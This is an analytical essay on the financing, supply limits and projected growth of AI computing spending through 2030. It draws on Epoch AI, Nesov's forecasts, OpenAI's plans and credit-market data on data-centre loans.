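In You's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 100% after 5.6. Epoch AI's November figure for the growth of the world's capacity is lower, at a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 100% after 3.7, in the autumn of 2029. They will hit a limit sooner than that, because Google, Meta and others will not give up all their chips.

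Growth in the market as a whole has already slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

OpenAI's plans also imply slower growth. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold. Even this may be optimistic, since The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to finish that year with about 2.4 GW, about a quarter more than the capacity it later disclosed.

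Once the leading developers can no longer gain a larger share of the industry's compute, their compute can quadruple each year only if the whole industry's does. Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, so capital expenditure would have to grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or 2.7, each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2027 figure is almost 1% of current gross world product, and the 2030 figure is about a sixth. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the leading developers' compute will grow more slowly.

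### Will lenders pay for it?

In August, Epoch AI examined how Anthropic could get nearly $50 billion of infrastructure built without paying for it up front. Most of the money came from institutional investors, and Anthropic's suppliers guaranteed much of it.

AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom must then cover whatever is still owed on the loans it backs, up to a reported $29 billion.

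| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, partly because they lack the guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year, the most that Broadcom's support could be saving on the A2 loan.

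The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres for Fluidstack, which will provide the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google will cover part of the lenders' losses. The loans for the Lake Mariner site in New York still carry 7.75% interest, possibly because lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

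Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom and the lead investors, Apollo and Blackstone, describe the chip loan as the first under a platform for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would require up to $690 billion in chip loans. Broadcom's guarantees would cover up to $580 billion, minus whatever Anthropic and other customers had already repaid. For comparison, all AI-related borrowers had issued a little over $500 billion of debt in 2026 by early December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

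AI shares and bonds fell in the autumn, which was the first serious test of that conclusion. CNA published a Reuters analysis of how much the spread, the extra interest investors demand compared with safe government debt, rose over three months. The right-hand columns apply each rise to a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion and is financed entirely with debt.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (percentage points) | Extra interest per year | As a share of Oracle's price per gigawatt-year |
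|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | 0.15 | $57M | 0.4% |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 | $114M | 0.9% |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 | $448M | 3.4% |
| Oracle | 1.78 | $676M | 5.1% |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 | $2.1bn | 16% |

For a typical data centre project, the increase adds about 3% to the price of computing. Chips improve by that much in a month, so more expensive loans alone would hardly slow purchases, except at companies like CoreWeave. A refusal to lend would slow them far more, and there were some signs of that in October. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported that banks were finding it harder to pass AI loans on to insurers and other investors. The cost of insuring debt from Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX against default also rose to levels more common among junk-rated borrowers. Broadcom's case matters most for Epoch AI's argument, because the value of Broadcom's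 guarantee depends on its own credit.

Even so, the largest buyers and suppliers kept raising money:

- Oracle sold $20 billion of bonds and shares in November and announced that it had all the funding it needs for its OpenAI contract, as Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports. That includes financing from its vendors. Bond investors are less confident than Oracle. Its debt has a BBB rating but trades more like single-B debt, several steps lower, according to UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely*.
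- OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target to $15–20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and about $11 billion had arrived by 6 November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).
- Anthropic went public despite the turmoil and is worth about $1.5 trillion, according to cash.ch's *ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* (2026).
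- CoreWeave plans to avoid new unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. It still expects to borrow at 7–7.5% against Nvidia chips, which would cover more than 90% of the related spending.

OpenAI could also get through 2027 without new investors if its revenue triples as planned. It held over $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September. It expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

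Epoch AI's conclusion has so far held for purchases of today's size. Lenders still fund capacity that has a strong tenant, a guarantor or good collateral. But the guarantors are becoming riskier. In 2025, OpenAI gave up on building its own data centres because lenders offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. A year later, investors have raised Oracle's borrowing costs too.

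Purchases several times larger would depend even more on outside money. According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web, the five largest data centre operators will raise their yearly capital expenditure by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow will rise by only about $340 billion. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that their combined spending already exceeded their cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet, whose cash flow is among the strongest, recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

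### Chips, power and neighbours

For now, supply limits purchases more than money does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the supply chain could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张 in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. Memory is scarce and expensive. Broadcom warns that land, power and finished buildings will determine when its chips for OpenAI can start running.

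A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have to start most of the sites for 2028 by the end of 2026. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI alone has a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, a comparable amount.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Another 14 months at that pace would take it from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to about 6 million by January 2028. But Meta's Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI names for that date, should have only 3.7 million.

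Local opposition is harder to predict. On the Thursday after the November midterms, US shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value over fears of stricter rules for data centres. The next day, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep building, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Google had just announced a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming.

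These limits restrict computing more than spending. When chips or sites run short, prices rise. If the price elasticity of demand is close to one, as the OpenRouter data suggest, buyers spend about the same total and get less computing.

### Forecasts for 2030

**The leading supercomputer.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power use doubled every year. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 MW of power. If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

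The leading system is slightly ahead of the trend so far. On that trend, it should have had about 930,000 H100-equivalents and cost $22 billion by November 2026. The actual leader, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the GB200's price, its chips would cost about $22 billion, before servers and networking.

**The training trend.** *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, extended the trends in compute, power and data and found that developers could probably overcome each possible bottleneck. In November 2026, Epoch AI still thought the trends in training compute and cost would continue through 2030.

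The dollar figures make that hard to believe without an economic transformation. If the cost of the most expensive run grows by a factor of 3.5 a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it will reach about $260 billion in July 2030. If such runs made up a tenth of the developer's budget, as at OpenAI in 2024, the developer would spend $2.6 trillion a year on research compute. At the older growth rate, a factor of 2.4 a year, the run would cost a more manageable $40 billion and all research compute $400 billion a year.

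**The case for a slowdown.** The best-known argument against continued growth is *Slowdown After 2028*, by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of a leading training system grew by a factor of 3.55 a year, and its cost grew by a factor of 2.35. At that rate, a system that cost about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and one costing $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2030 system probably could not be built unless AI had become far more capable by then.

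If budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. Developers would increase their training compute 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then need another 22 years to do it again if price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the older estimate. At the newer estimate of 1.49, they would need 19 years.

Nesov also expected natural text to run out. The efficient designs that developers now use need more text for each unit of compute. He estimated that a model trained on the 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets in 2025 had about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat data several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. A shortage of useful data would make a larger training run less valuable, even if somebody could pay for it.

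Readers raised two objections to the cost estimates. One commenter thought Nvidia's profit margins could shrink once demand stops growing so fast, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by only about three. Another argued that chip production would keep growing, and expected compute to grow by a factor of 1.56 a year after the slowdown instead of 1.4.

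Known plans suggest that growth is already slower than Nesov projected. Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power he expected from a single system in 2028, though a developer could link several sites. In 2026, Nesov described a more gradual path in which training power would double each year, from about 300 MW for current models to perhaps 10 GW in 2031. At today's prices, building 10 GW would cost $380 billion. He thinks models grew faster between September 2025 and September 2026 than they ever will again.

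In February, OpenAI targeted $600 billion of compute spending through 2030 and forecast more than $280 billion of revenue for that year, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). The July presentation that Stan describes raised the spending target to $856 billion, including infrastructure, and the revenue forecast to $350 billion.

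Neither plan gives yearly figures that are public, but a smooth path from $50 billion in 2026 fills the gap:

| Plan | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Revenue in 2030 | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 45% | $221bn | $280bn | 79% |
| July | 64% | $365bn | $350bn | 104% |

Both shares are below 2026's 140%, so OpenAI expects compute to become a smaller burden even as the bill rises four- to sevenfold. But between the two plans, it raised its spending forecast by more than its revenue forecast. The July figures may overstate the burden, because OpenAI's partners will finance much of the construction. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than it forecast in May.

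### A gigawatt for $20 billion

Sam Altman has suggested that the price of a gigawatt could fall by half. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI had committed to 30 GW for $1.4 trillion, or $47 billion per gigawatt. He wanted to eventually add a gigawatt every week, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* reports that OpenAI hoped to pay "like $20 billion over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment" per gigawatt.

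A cheaper gigawatt would not make OpenAI's purchases smaller if it bought one every week:

52 gigawatts × $20 billion = $1.04 trillion a year

To grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, OpenAI and its suppliers have to add about 5.6 GW a year, which costs $262 billion a year at $47 billion per gigawatt. Under Altman's longer-term plan, the price per gigawatt would fall by 57%, but the number of gigawatts added each year would rise ninefold. Yearly spending would therefore quadruple to about $1 trillion, the figure in the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025).

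The lower price is also far from certain, because better chips have so far increased the computing power per gigawatt without reducing the price per gigawatt. A price of $20 billion would probably require chipmakers to accept much lower margins. OpenAI is trying to avoid chipmakers' current margins by designing its own chip with Broadcom. Broadcom plans to install 1.3 GW of these chips in its 2027 financial year.

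### What the forecasts have in common

The forecasts cover different things, from the hardware at one site to a whole industry's yearly spending, so their dollar figures are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What it covers | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Hardware of the leading supercomputer | Cost doubles every year | $200bn in 2030 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | One training system | Cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year until money runs out | $140bn in 2028; $770bn in 2030 unlikely |
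| Nesov, 2026 | Capacity for training one model | Power doubles every year | 10 GW in 2031, or $380bn at today's cost |
| OpenAI's July plan | One company's compute and infrastructure | Revenue reaches $350bn | $856bn over 2026–2030 |
| Altman's aspiration | Yearly construction for one company | A gigawatt costs $20bn | $1tn a year, with no date |
| Epoch AI's limit | All AI capital expenditure | Compute keeps quadrupling | $19tn in 2030, without an economic transformation infeasible |

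None of them expects the largest purchases to shrink before 2030. Nesov expects growth in compute to slow and spending to level off at several times today's amount.

### Spending at different rates of growth

The scenarios below start from $1 trillion in 2027 and apply the spending identity, assuming that price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Compute bought grows each year by a factor of | Spending grows by a factor of | Compute bought in 2030 (2027 = 1) | Spending in 2030 | Share of today's gross world product |
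|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 64 | $19tn | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 16 | $4.7tn | 4% |
| 1.49 | 1.0 | 3.3 | $1tn | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | $0.5tn | 0.5% |

The whole market is now growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Under OpenAI's July plan, spending would rise 64% a year, enough to buy 2.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. But even $4.7 trillion would be a very large share of the world economy to spend on one kind of equipment, and lenders have just become more cautious. Unless AI revenue keeps multiplying, annual growth by a factor between 1.49 and 2.5 seems more likely by the end of the decade.

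The results depend on how fast chips improve. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending would grow by a factor of 1.5 or 1.8 a year at the ends of Epoch AI's interval for price-performance, instead of 1.7. While chips are scarce, a company that rents them may get none of the improvement, and its bill would then grow as fast as its compute use.

### When purchases would fall

Total spending falls in dollars when the compute bought grows by less than 49% a year, and how weak demand would have to be for that depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. With a constant price elasticity e:

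growth of spending = growth of demand at a constant price × 1.49^(e − 1)

If e is 1.11, the preferred estimate from OpenRouter, spending falls only if demand at a constant price shrinks by more than 4% a year. If e is 0.55, spending falls even when that demand grows by up to 20% a year. Demand is now growing much faster than that, so spending would fall only if growth slowed sharply or reversed, for example because customers did not find new models worth paying for.

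Such a break would hit the companies that build data centres before it hit the bills of those that rent them. Builders pay for additions to the stock of chips, while renters pay for the whole stock they use. Suppose that the world's stock rose from 10 to 26 million H100-equivalents last year, the recent growth rate. Ignoring replacements, builders' spending this year depends on how much larger a stock their customers want:

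| Stock grows this year by a factor of | Chips added (million H100-equivalents) | Change in builders' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 41.6 | Up 74% |
| 1.92 | 24 | None |
| 1.5 | 13 | Down 45% |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | Down 78% |

Even if customers wanted 50% more computing than last year, builders would cut their spending almost in half. Renters' bills could still rise, by up to 50% if rents stayed the same. By the same arithmetic, progress would continue if budgets stopped growing, because with flat spending the world's stock of compute would still almost double in the first year.

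Purchases can shrink relative to revenue much more easily, because revenue only has to grow faster than spending. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips keep improving, revenue has to grow by more than 68% a year. In OpenAI's July plan, revenue grows only a little faster than spending, at 77% a year against 64%. If compute quadrupled each year, revenue would have to grow more than 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic has exceeded that rate for several years, but no company can sustain it for long starting from $80 billion.

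### What automated AI research would change

If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, three of the quantities in these conditions would change, with different effects on spending.

Automation could speed up chip design. If chips improved twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, price-performance would grow by a factor of 1.49², or about 2.22, each year. If the compute bought grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, spending would rise by only 13% a year, and it would fall if compute grew by a factor of less than 2.22. Limits on factories, memory and power would probably delay these gains, since designs can improve much faster than anyone can build new plants.

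Automation would also make compute more useful, since agents let researchers run more experiments, so developers would probably want to buy more at any given price. Nesov describes how this effect could last for years. In his scenario, AI systems build each new generation of models but still learn slowly, because much of the learning happens only when a new model is trained. Progress would then continue to depend on larger training systems, which would require larger purchases.

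The greatest threat to absolute spending is a discovery that makes large training runs unnecessary. Humans learn from far less data than language models do, so far more efficient methods must be possible in principle. If automated researchers found one and rivals copied it quickly, developers would have little reason to pay for the largest clusters. Spending would then depend on whether people wanted enough of the cheaper AI to keep the chips busy.

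Whether automated research raises or lowers compute spending as a share of revenue depends on how much of the gain goes to developers and how much to chip owners. Suppose it lets a developer quadruple both its revenue and its compute in a year. If chips get cheaper at the usual rate, the developer's compute bill grows by a factor of 2.7 and falls by a third as a share of revenue. If chip owners instead double their rents because each chip can now do more valuable work, the bill grows eightfold and doubles as a share of revenue.
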